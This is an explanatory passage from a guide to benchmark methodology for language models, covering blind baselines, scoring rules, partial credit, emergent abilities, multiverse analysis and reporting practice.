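This average is the blind baseline, the score a model can get without solving the questions. A score of 50% is well above the baseline under exact match but barely above it under mean relative accuracy. Under the logarithmic score, 90% is lower than what a model gets by always answering 4. The weighted average over five tolerances has a baseline of 20% here, because none of the four wrong answers is within 10% of the correct one.

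If S is a model's score and S₀ the blind baseline, the corrected score is

(S − S₀) / (1 − S₀).

The corrected score, (S − S₀)/(1 − S₀), is 0 for a model that only matches the baseline score S₀ and 1 for a perfect model. A raw score of 70% becomes 62.5% under exact match, where S₀ is 20%, but 42% under mean relative accuracy, where S₀ is 48%. The correction only changes the scale, so models that answered the same questions keep their order. It multiplies the gaps between scores and the standard error by the same factor, 1/(1 − S₀), which is about 1.9 when S₀ is 48%.

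*MUSEBENCH* (Fan, Seo and colleagues, 2026), a test about films, games and other arts, applies this correction to each multiple-choice question separately because the number of options varies from four to eight. A wrong answer scores −0.33 with four options and −0.14 with eight. This gives the questions slightly different weights, so the ranking of models can change.

The same benchmark also has questions with several right options, where partial credit rewards a different blind strategy, choosing every option. The researchers report F1, which combines the share of chosen options that are right with the share of right options that the model chose. If three of six options are right, a model that chooses all six gets an F1 of 67%. On the questions about games, the video model LongVU chose 92% of the right options and had an F1 of 68%, but it chose exactly the right set only 1.7% of the time.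 Claude Opus 4.6 had a lower F1, 60%, but chose exactly the right set 18% of the time.

The baseline is higher when the true answers vary less. The answers to real Fermi problems span many powers of ten. Kalyan and colleagues tried a wide range of constants on such problems and found that always answering 1,000 earned 0.22. That is far below the 95% in the table, yet a language model they had trained on such problems scored only 0.21 when it answered directly. Their best simple alternative, a small network that predicts a number from the wording of the question, reached 0.32, or 0.13 after the correction.

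Yang and colleagues published a baseline of this kind with VSI-Bench, based on the most frequent answer to each type of question. Seven of the twelve open models they tested scored below the benchmark's chance level. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) used the same scoring rule and kind of baseline for a newer test in *Benchmarking Visual State Tracking in Multimodal Video Understanding*. Only two models, both Gemini, beat the baseline, and only modestly, while people scored 90.5%. A model that scores below such a baseline may still be using information from the video, because the baseline is calculated from the test's most common answers, which the model isn't given.

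A blind strategy can also do better than giving a constant answer. In *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), several of whom helped create VSI-Bench, looked for patterns in the benchmark that allow correct answers without the video. More than half of the counting questions have the answer 2. Dishwashers and other household objects vary little in size, so guessing a typical size is usually close enough to earn credit under mean relative accuracy.

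To measure the effect, the researchers divided the test questions into five parts. They trained a random forest, a simple statistical method, on the questions and answers in four parts and tested it on the fifth, repeating this until they had tested it on every part. Without using the images, it scored 43.0%, compared with 34.0% for giving the most frequent answers. Part of the gain came from several questions sharing one scene, and when the researchers kept all questions about a scene in the same part, the score fell to 38.8%.

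The researchers describe the 43.0% as an audit of the benchmark, not as the performance of a blind model, because the method learned from the answers to other test questions. It would therefore be an unfair S₀ for a model that has never seen such answers. They also trained a language model, Qwen2-7B, in the same way on the text alone. Its score rose from 24.0% to 46.0% on numerical questions and from 25.5% to 39.1% on multiple-choice ones. The larger gain on numerical questions fits the idea that partial credit increases the score a model can get by guessing typical values, but the two kinds of question also differ in subject.

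The same model's score without the essential information is often a fairer S₀. Brown and colleagues trained a video model on 10,000 questions made from the same templates as VSI-Bench. Its score rose from 36.7% to 57.1% with the video, but also from 25.9% to 44.7% without it. If S₀ is the score without the video, the corrected score rose only from 15% to 22%. They then removed 54% of the VSI-Bench questions, mainly those that were easy to guess. The trained model's score without the video fell from 44.7% to 32.0%, and its score with the video fell less, from 57.1% to 48.7%.

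In the running example, the evaluator can enter the twenty stored true answers in a spreadsheet, try a range of constants and see which scores best. If this baseline score is high, the easiest remedy is to change the numbers in the questions so that the true answers differ more in size. The evaluator could also get each model's own blind score by deleting the numbers from the questions and asking the model to guess anyway.

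### How the rule changes the best answer

Suppose a model cannot work out an answer but assigns a probability of 40% to 1, 30% to 10 and 30% to 11. The answer with the highest average score depends on the scoring rule.

| Rule | Best answer |
|---|---|
| Exact match | 1 |
| Absolute tolerance of 1 | 10.5 |
| Mean relative accuracy | just under 10.5 |
| Logarithmic score | 10 |
| Weighted average over five tolerances | 1 |
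| Smallest average squared error | 6.7 |

If a model assigns a 40% probability to the answer being 1, and 30% each to 10 and 11, its best answer depends on the scoring rule. Under exact match, the best answer is 1, which is right 40% of the time. With a tolerance of 1, an answer of 10, 10.5 or 11 is best, because each is close enough to count as right whenever the truth is 10 or 11, which is 60% of the time. Under squared error, the best answer is the mean, 0.4 × 1 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.3 × 11 = 6.7, even though the model assigns zero probability to that number.

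Forecasters have long had this problem. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, simulated 100,000 daily forecasts of a volatile asset price by three forecasters. One knew the process that generated the prices and always forecast the true mean. The other two ignored the data; one always said 5 and the other always said 0.05. The informed forecaster clearly won on squared error. The one who always said 0.05 narrowly won on absolute error, and had an average percentage error about one-eighteenth of the informed forecaster's. When Gneiting divided the error by the forecast instead of the outcome, the one who always said 5 won. The informed forecaster lost under these three rules because they reward forecasting something other than the mean, which for absolute error is the median.

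Percentage error favours low forecasts because a positive forecast can never be more than 100% too low but can be many times too high. Mean relative accuracy has a milder version of this bias. An answer of 4 earns some credit for any truth between 2.67 and 8, so it can earn credit when it is much further below the truth than it could be above it. An unsure model therefore scores better by answering slightly low.

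Gneiting concludes that anyone who asks for a forecast should either disclose the scoring rule in advance or ask for a specific quantity, such as the mean or the median, and use a rule that rewards it. The same applies to language models. A request for just the height of a stool in centimetres leaves open whether the answer should be the most likely height, the median or the mean. If one model gives the most likely value and another the median, their scores differ even if they have equally good information about stools.

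An evaluator who uses the logarithmic score can ask for the median, which is the best answer as long as no plausible true value is a thousand times larger or smaller. Under exact match, the evaluator can ask for the single most likely value. The best answer under mean relative accuracy is harder to describe briefly, so the prompt should explain the rule itself. These instructions matter for estimates and for calculations too long for the model to finish reliably. They don't matter when the model can do the calculation, because a model that is sure of its answer should give that answer under every rule in the table. Running a few questions with and without the rule in the prompt would show whether a particular model adjusts its answers.

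### More information from each question

Partial credit also has a statistical advantage. Suppose two models each get half of twenty questions exactly right. The first model's wrong answers are 12% off, and the second's are off by a factor of two. Exact match gives both models 50% and would not distinguish them however many questions there were. Mean relative accuracy gives them 90% and 50%, and with one run per question this difference is about 3.5 times its standard error.

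Partial credit usually reduces the noise too. For a given average, scores between 0 and 1 have the largest variance when every answer is marked either 0 or 1, so intermediate scores reduce it. But a smaller standard error doesn't help distinguish models if the differences between their scores shrink by the same proportion. For example, giving every wrong answer half a point would halve both the standard error and every difference between models.

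*PHYBench* (Qiu, Guo and colleagues, 2025), a set of 500 physics problems whose answers are formulas, is a good example of a real gain. It scores each answer by how many changes it takes to turn the correct formula into the model's. An exact answer earns 100 points. An inexact one earns 60 − 100r, where r is the number of changes divided by the number of parts in the correct formula, or nothing if r is above 0.6. A formula with one wrong part out of twenty therefore earns 55 points.

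The researchers estimated by resampling that this score separates models as well with 500 problems as right-or-wrong marking does with about 1,500. The improvement in efficiency averaged 204% but varied widely, with a standard deviation of 80 points. The two methods ranked the models almost identically, so partial credit mainly made the same ranking more certain, which is what an evaluator with few questions needs. Tripling the number of questions would normally reduce the standard error by about 40%, so the gain from partial credit is equivalent to a reduction of that size.

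The extra precision of partial credit does not correct a faulty checker. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists review answers to six physics benchmarks. In one PHYBench problem about the tension in a rope, the correct formula was √6P/18. GPT-5.6 Sol gave the equivalent answer P/(3√6), and the partial-credit program scored it zero. On 100 PHYBench problems, the original marking gave the model 26.5%. After the reviewers had removed 13 flawed problems and replaced the program with a judge model, it scored 90.2%. Even if the model had failed all 13 removed problems, it would have scored about 78%, so most of the rise came from the change in marking. Partial credit can make such faults harder to notice, because a reader would be suspicious of a correct answer that scored zero but could mistake one that scored 40 for a near miss.

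For decimal answers, whether partial credit adds information depends on the size of the errors. If one model is always exact and another is always 4% off, mean relative accuracy gives both 100%, while exact match gives the first 100% and the second 0%. The ten tolerances in mean relative accuracy were meant for estimates of rooms and furniture. For the calculations in the running example, most of the useful differences are probably well below 5%, and only the weighted average distinguishes between errors that small.

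### The dispute over sudden gains

The choice between all-or-nothing scoring and partial credit was also central to a debate about how language models improve. In 2022, Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities", such as multi-step reasoning and some kinds of translation, which are absent in smaller models and appear suddenly in larger ones. In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that many of these jumps came from the scoring. According to the summary in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), they argued that a steady rise in the underlying chance of success can look like a sudden leap under all-or-nothing scoring, and found that most of the curves became smooth when they used continuous measures.

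The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains the mechanism with a hidden score that rises gradually with a model's size and a test that shows only whether the score has passed a threshold. Decimal answers behave the same way. Suppose each model in a series makes errors half as large as the one before: 40%, 20%, 10%, 5% and 2.5%. With a tolerance of 3%, the first four models score 0% and the fifth scores 100%. Under mean relative accuracy, the five scores are 20%, 60%, 80%, 90% and 100%. Exact match has a similar effect on long answers. If the chance of getting each digit right rises from 50% to 70% to 90%, the chance of getting all ten digits of an answer right rises from 0.1% to 3% to 35%.

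A jump under exact match is therefore weak evidence of a sudden change in the model, though Schaeffer and colleagues allowed that some sudden changes might be real. Later researchers looked for jumps that remain under continuous measures. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models' performance on two sets of multiple-choice questions during training. It compared accuracy with two continuous measures, including the probability that the model gave to the correct option. All three measures began to improve only once the model's general prediction error in training had fallen below a certain level.

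*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) tested models that were trained to add numbers and differed only in the random seed used. The models' results still formed separate clusters under a continuous measure of error, so the scoring threshold could not be the only cause. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* also reports simultaneous jumps in several continuous measures. These studies used particular tasks or small models, so they show that some jumps are real but not how common they are.

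The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) also objects to how the sceptics counted jumps. Scores of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% for four models of increasing size would fall short of their threshold for an emergent ability, although most people would call the last step a jump. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) adds that whether a measure reflects mastery of the task matters as well as its mathematical form. In the marble question, a model whose answer moves from 0.60 to 2/3 has gone from the wrong method to the right one, but its mean relative accuracy rises by only 0.2.

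A small evaluation has too few models to settle such a question, but it can avoid creating a jump by accident. If a new model scores far higher than its predecessor under exact match, the evaluator can compare the sizes of their errors on the same twenty questions. If the older model's answers were usually within 1% or 2% of the correct values, the improvement was probably gradual. If they were far off, the scoring rule alone does not explain the jump.

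## The three choices applied to the same results

The cut-off, the repeated runs and the scoring rule also affect each other. Suppose two more models, C and D, take the pre-test and the main evaluation of the running example. In the long run, Model C gets 60% of the questions exactly right and misses the other 40% by more than half of the true value. Model D gets 40% exactly right, misses another 50% by 12% of the true value, and misses the remaining 10% by more than half.

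An answer that is 12% off scores 0 under exact match, 0.8 under mean relative accuracy and 1 under a 15% tolerance. Model C's expected score is 60% under all three rules, while Model D's is 40%, 80% and 90% respectively.

| Scoring rule | Model C | Model D | Chance that C passes the pre-test | Chance that D passes | Lead on twenty questions, one run each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 60% | 40% | 0.63 | 0.17 | C by 1.3 standard errors |
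| Mean relative accuracy | 60% | 80% | 0.63 | 0.98 | D by 1.6 standard errors |
| 15% tolerance | 60% | 90% | 0.63 | above 0.99 | D by 2.3 standard errors |

For mean relative accuracy, a pass means a total of at least six points on the ten questions.

The scoring rule largely determines whether Model D appears in the final table. If the two models' results are independent, the exact-match table includes only Model C 53% of the time, neither model 31% of the time, and both about 10% of the time. With the 15% tolerance, both appear 63% of the time and Model D appears alone 37% of the time. Readers of the exact-match table would usually not know that Model D had taken part, even though nine out of ten of its answers were within 12% of the truth.

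### Why more runs do not settle the order

A model's expected score depends on the scoring rule, so averaging over more runs cannot remove the rule's effect. A thousand runs would make the evaluator more certain of both results, but Model C would still lead by about 20 points under exact match and trail by about 20 under mean relative accuracy.

A longer pre-test increases the effect on inclusion. With forty questions and a cut-off of 24, Model D passes about 1% of the time under exact match and almost always with the 15% tolerance.

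Extra runs do change the expected score if the evaluator averages the answers before marking them. Suppose Model D's 12% errors are equally likely to be too high or too low, and occur on the same questions in every run. The average of three answers is 12% off one time in four and 4% off the rest of the time. With a 5% tolerance, Model D's score would rise from 40% to 77.5%.

With one run on each of the twenty questions, chance could explain the order under either exact match or mean relative accuracy. A right-or-wrong score has a variance of 0.24 at an accuracy of 60% or 40%, so the standard error of the difference is √((0.24 + 0.24)/20), or 15.5 points. Model C's 20-point lead is 1.3 standard errors. Under mean relative accuracy, the variance of Model D's scores falls to 0.08 because most of them are 0.8 or 1, which lowers the standard error to 12.6 points. Model D's 20-point lead is 1.6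 standard errors.

Even with the 15% tolerance, whether Model D's lead is significant depends on the method. The lead is 2.3 standard errors, which looks significant, but the Fisher test gives a probability of 0.065 for a difference at least as extreme as 18 right answers against 12. It is a worse problem if an evaluator tries several tolerances and reports the one that produces a significant lead. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) explains that a p-value can be invalid even when a researcher runs only one test, if they chose it after seeing the data.

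More questions would reduce the role of chance, but the rules would still rank the models differently. To detect the 20-point differences reliably, by the standards used earlier, the evaluator needs about 94 questions under exact match and 63 under mean relative accuracy. With a hundred questions, the evaluator could probably show that Model C is significantly better under exact match, or that Model D is significantly better under mean relative accuracy. Model C is the better choice for the shop's profit margin, where an answer that is off by 12% is useless, and Model D is better for rough estimates.

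### How the choices combine

The effect of one choice can depend on another, which statisticians call an interaction. The table below gives the average score of the included models, assuming each model's pre-test result equals its expected score.

| Scoring rule | No cut-off | Cut-off of six out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 50% | 60% |
| 15% tolerance | 75% | 75% |

The cut-off raises the average by 10 points under exact match, because it removes Model D, but does not change it under the 15% tolerance. Researchers often summarise such results with a regression that gives each choice one effect. Here the regression would estimate the cut-off's effect at 5 points, which is wrong under both rules. *Pinpointing Pivot Points* (2026) makes this objection to regression summaries in general, because they assume that the choices have independent effects that add up. An evaluator with only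 a few combinations can avoid the problem by reporting all the results.

Suppose the evaluator considers three cut-offs (none, four and six), four summaries (the first run, the mean of three, a majority vote and success on every run) and five scoring rules (exact match, tolerances of 1%, 5% and 15%, and mean relative accuracy). The majority vote and success on every run need right-or-wrong scores, so mean relative accuracy works with only the other two summaries. That leaves 3 × (4 × 4 + 2) = 54 possible tables from one set of answers.

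Many of the 54 combinations may produce identical tables. If each model gives the same answers in every run and both get their expected pre-test scores, there are only four different tables. Model C is ahead or alone in 36 of the combinations, and Model D is ahead in 18.

### Multiverse analysis

A multiverse analysis reports the result under every reasonable combination of choices. A specification curve plots these results side by side, with marks below each one showing which options produced it. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) traces the two methods to papers by Steegen and colleagues in 2016 and Simonsohn and colleagues in 2020. Both methods keep the data and the question fixed and vary only the analysis.

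The method can show that a published result depends on a few decisions. *Exploring the Garden of Forking Paths in Empirical Software Engineering Research* (2025) applied it to an earlier study and found that only a few combinations of decisions gave a similar outcome. The specification curve showed that the way time was modelled strongly influenced the outcome, while one statistical setting seemed to make no difference.

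The share of combinations in which a model is ahead is not the probability that it is better. In the example, Model C is ahead in two thirds of the 54 combinations, but only because three of the five scoring rules reject a 12% error. Adding tolerances of 20%, 25% and 30% would create 36 more combinations, all with Model D ahead, so Model D would lead in 54 of 90.

The results conflicted because they mixed two questions, whether a model calculates exactly and whether it gives good rough estimates. It is better to decide first which of these the user needs. If the user needs exact calculations, the 15% tolerance and mean relative accuracy are unsuitable, and Model C is ahead or alone in all 36 remaining combinations. If the user needs rough estimates, only those two rules are suitable, and Model D leads in all 18 combinations that use them.

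Too many alternatives can also make an analysis unreadable. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026) repeated a social-science analysis in 960 combinations, some using language models, and had to split the specification curve into separate charts by algorithm and statistical test. *Agentic Path Maps* (2026) warns that many alternatives, or poorly justified ones, can hide real effects.

Even a large multiverse contains only the choices its author thought of. *ForkSCOPE* cites a 2022 project by Breznau and colleagues in which many teams analysed the same data. The decisions the organisers could identify explained 2.6% of the variance in the results and left 95.2% unexplained.

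### Applications to language models

Researchers have applied the idea both to language models that label text and to language models under test. In 2025, Baumann and colleagues used models to label texts for 37 tasks and tested 2,361 hypotheses on the labels. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) reports that 31% of the conclusions were wrong when the model, prompt or settings varied. Someone who deliberately searched for a suitable set-up could reverse the sign of 68% of the statistically significant effects.

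In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 compare answers from GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini to 500 prompts. Yorke tested all eight combinations of three choices: which judging criteria to use, whether the judge reasoned before its verdict, and whether the instructions described the task as coding assistance. Yorke ran the default combination three times and the others twice, always with the same prompts and answers.

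On a scale where 50 means a draw, GPT-4.1 mini scored between 53.0 and 53.9 against o3-mini in the four set-ups where the judge reasoned first. In the four where the judge gave only a verdict, it scored between 49.4 and 49.9, which put o3-mini narrowly ahead. The verdict-only instructions also left out other steps, such as checking for errors, so the lack of reasoning may not be the only cause.

Repeating the default set-up moved the overall score by about one point but changed the outcome on 21.2% of the prompts. Switching to criteria that put accuracy first changed the outcome on 26.9%, only 6.7 percentage points more than the average for unchanged repeats of the two set-ups. With a single run of each set-up, Yorke could not have separated the effect of the instructions from chance. Yorke recommends choosing a small set of alternative set-ups in advance and repeating each one.

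Public leaderboards rarely allow such an experiment, but readers can sometimes apply different rules to the published results. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (Huang, 2026) does this for AI agents. On AgentRewardBench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet came first when experts marked the results, and GPT-4o came first when GPT-4o-mini marked them. On tau2-bench, scores were 17.7 to 20.4 points higher when success in any of four attempts counted than when only one attempt was allowed.

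Huang also compared all 45 pairs among the top ten entries on SWE-bench Verified, after giving each software project equal weight. In 39 pairs, the difference was either too uncertain or smaller than two points, the smallest difference Huang treated as important. Only five pairs had a clear winner that did not depend on the weighting, and after a correction for making 45 comparisons at once, no pair did. So for most pairs, the evidence was too weak to establish an order even under one fixed rule.

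Some rankings hardly change. *FinTrace* (2026) ranked 13 models by the average of nine measures of how well they used financial tools. Using the median instead, or giving equal weight to groups of measures, left the top seven in the same order and swapped only one pair in the middle of the table. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for German public administration, more specific prompts raised scores. The typical prompt effect was about 14% of the gap between the best and worst of 15 models. The strong and weak groups stayed separate, but models in the middle often changed places.

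Both results fit the two-model example, where the order changes because half of Model D's answers are near misses and none of Model C's are. If all the models made near misses equally often, a wider tolerance would raise their scores by similar amounts. The order can also change when the rule differs from model to model. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) tested embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for uses such as search. It found meaningful changes in rank when one model got its best prompt and all the others got the default.

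### Total evaluation error

Messing's Total Evaluation Error method, published in April 2026, separates uncertainty that shrinks with more data from uncertainty due to design choices, which does not. Questions, prompt wordings and runs belong to the first group because the evaluator could have drawn others of the same kind, and averaging over more of them gives a more precise result. Temperature, the choice of model and the scoring method belong to the second group. Messing recommends reporting how sensitive the result is to these choices, citing Steegen and colleagues. By the same reasoning, a cut-off belongs in the second group.

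For one model at one temperature, and leaving out terms for how temperature affects particular questions and wordings, the formula is

variance of the score = q/N + p/V + i/(N × V) + e/(N × V × R).

Here q is the variance between questions and p is the variance between prompt wordings. The term i is the variance that arises because a wording may help on some questions and hurt on others, and e is the remaining variance between runs. N is the number of questions, V the number of wordings and R the number of runs per wording.

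The formula suggests that the evaluator in the running example would do better to run three wordings once each than one wording three times. Both designs take sixty answers. The first and last terms are the same in both, but the two middle terms are a third as large with three wordings. However, the evaluator can no longer tell differences between wordings from differences between runs, and has to give every model the same three wordings for the scores to be comparable.

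Messing tested the method on safety judgments, using 36 prompts from the AILuminate benchmark. Four models answered each prompt, and Messing dropped three refusals, which left 141 answers. Three judge models rated each answer as safe or unsafe, eight times for each combination of five wordings and three temperatures. The 50,760 ratings cost about $12. Disagreement between judges about particular answers accounted for 43.9% of the variance, while wording and temperature each accounted for less than 5%.

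The results also showed that repeated runs can add little precision. Using three judges and three wordings, without repeated runs, gave an estimated standard error 49% lower than using one judge and one wording, but required nine times as many judgements. The full design, with five wordings and eight repetitions, required 120 times as many judgements as the simplest one and reduced the error by only another 3%.

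On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, Messing compared ways to divide the same number of answers between questions and wordings, using a pool of 200 questions. Adding questions first and then wordings roughly halved the error of the usual single-wording evaluation. Differences between questions made up 43.4% of the variance and wording only 0.5%, but extra wordings still helped because using more questions does not reduce the variance from wording. With 200 questions, the variance from questions falls to 0.434/200, or about 0.002, which is less than half the 0.005 from wording. With 20 questions it is about 0.022, so the choice of questions matters far more than the wording.

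The usual 95% intervals were slightly too narrow, containing the true MMLU accuracy 91% to 93% of the time. The new intervals contained it at least 98% of the time, so they were wider than they needed to be.

In a third test, Messing tried 45 combinations of wording, judge and temperature and compared their verdicts on 50 answers with the majority view of nine people. Single combinations were 66% to 84% accurate, with a mean of 76.3%. Averaging over judges and temperatures gave 80% accuracy, which beat 73% of the single combinations. The best combination was more accurate, but nobody could have identified it in advance.

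The smallest pilot Messing recommends has 30 questions, each asked in two wordings with three runs per wording, which gives 180 answers and costs less than a dollar. Even this pilot has more questions than the main evaluation in the running example, and it only identifies the largest source of variance.

### What a reader needs to redo the choices

An evaluator who cannot run a multiverse analysis can publish enough for others to do it.

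| What to publish | What a reader can do with it |
|---|---|
| Pre-test scores of all models, including the excluded ones | See which models another cut-off would have included |
| The result of every run on every question | Replace the mean with another summary and calculate the intervals again |
| The models' raw answers and the stored true answers | Apply another scoring rule and look for correct answers that the program rejected |
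| The scoring program | Reproduce the published scores |
| A dated plan with the cut-off, number of runs and scoring rule | Check that the evaluator made these choices before seeing the results |

A reader can later change the scoring rule or the summary, or use fewer runs than the evaluator did. A cut-off is harder to undo because the excluded models never answered the twenty questions.

The scoring program matters even when the rule seems obvious. Desai and colleagues compared their marking question by question with HELM's, an evaluation project at Stanford University. The two agreed closely on GSM8K, the school mathematics problems, but disagreed substantially on some other benchmarks. In some cases one was consistently more lenient.

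Publishing results for individual questions also lets others check more. Huang could try different weights for two leaderboards that released only grouped scores, but could not calculate the uncertainty from individual tasks. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that publishing results for each question should become the norm, partly because they show which questions are no longer informative.

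Official guidance covers most of this list. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced the draft NIST AI 800-2 in January 2026 and invited comments until the end of March. The draft's practices are voluntary, and its last part covers analysing and reporting results. As quoted in Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft advises evaluators to consider reporting "both aggregate statistics and item-level results". It describes releasing full transcripts as an emerging practice and advises evaluators to qualify their claims. It also warns that the analysis may not account for factors such as the prompt format. The Princeton researchers want the draft to also recommend reporting how much results vary between runs on each task.

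The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science gives more detail about preparation and record-keeping in a document that the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* presented in July 2026. The document asks evaluators to record the number of runs, how they combined them, the scoring settings and the exact version of the code. They should also list the settings they tried and discarded, so that readers can see how many combinations came before the published one.

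The Network calls preregistration best practice. Evaluators write and approve the plan, and even a draft of the report, before they start work with the model. The Network also tells them to adjust prompts and settings on different questions from those in the final score. As a rule of thumb, it suggests using 70% to 80% of the questions for adjustment and 20% to 30% for the final evaluation. With twenty questions, that would leave only four to six for the final score. In the running example, the evaluator could make the adjustments on the ten pre-test questions instead.

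The Network asks evaluators to keep full logs, while NIST's draft also encourages them to share results. The Network leaves the interpretation of results outside its scope and does not ask for a list of excluded models or their scores, so an evaluator could follow its document closely and still publish a table that omits Model D.

### Cost and leaked questions

This reporting takes little work for a short evaluation with automatic marking. If eight models take the pre-test and five pass, the complete record has 80 pre-test answers and 300 main answers, which fit in one spreadsheet. Rescoring them under another rule requires no new answers. Running the main evaluation on the three excluded models too would add 180 answers. Yorke published the raw output of every run in a study that called the judge 17,000 times.

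The cost objection is stronger when people mark the answers or each run takes hours of computing. The Network acknowledges that evaluators with few resources have to set priorities, and says it is still an open question which items should come first. In the running example, the raw answers should come first because readers can calculate most of the rest from them.

A more serious objection is that developers can train a model on published questions, and the model's score then no longer shows how well it handles new ones. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's industry department (ISED), recommends publishing the scoring formula or code but withholding part of the questions. It argues that only withholding a large share reduces the risk substantially, because developers can use published questions to generate similar ones for training. It also suggests giving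 trusted bodies, such as governments, more detail than the public.

NIST has started a programme that tests models on data they have not seen. It will begin with models that process both images and text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. A small evaluator lacks such institutional backing, but can publish numerical errors without the questions. If the correct answer is 3.72 and the model answers 3.70, the evaluator can publish the error as −0.54%. Readers can then apply any relative tolerance, mean relative accuracy or the logarithmic score, and can summarise the runs differently. They cannot check whether the evaluator's program extracted the right number or whether the stored answer was correct, so someone independent should see the full record.

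For decimal calculations, the evaluator can also publish all twenty questions after the evaluation and write new ones with different numbers for the next evaluation. This works less well for questions that took an expert an hour to write. For those, publishing a few examples and the errors on the rest is a reasonable compromise.
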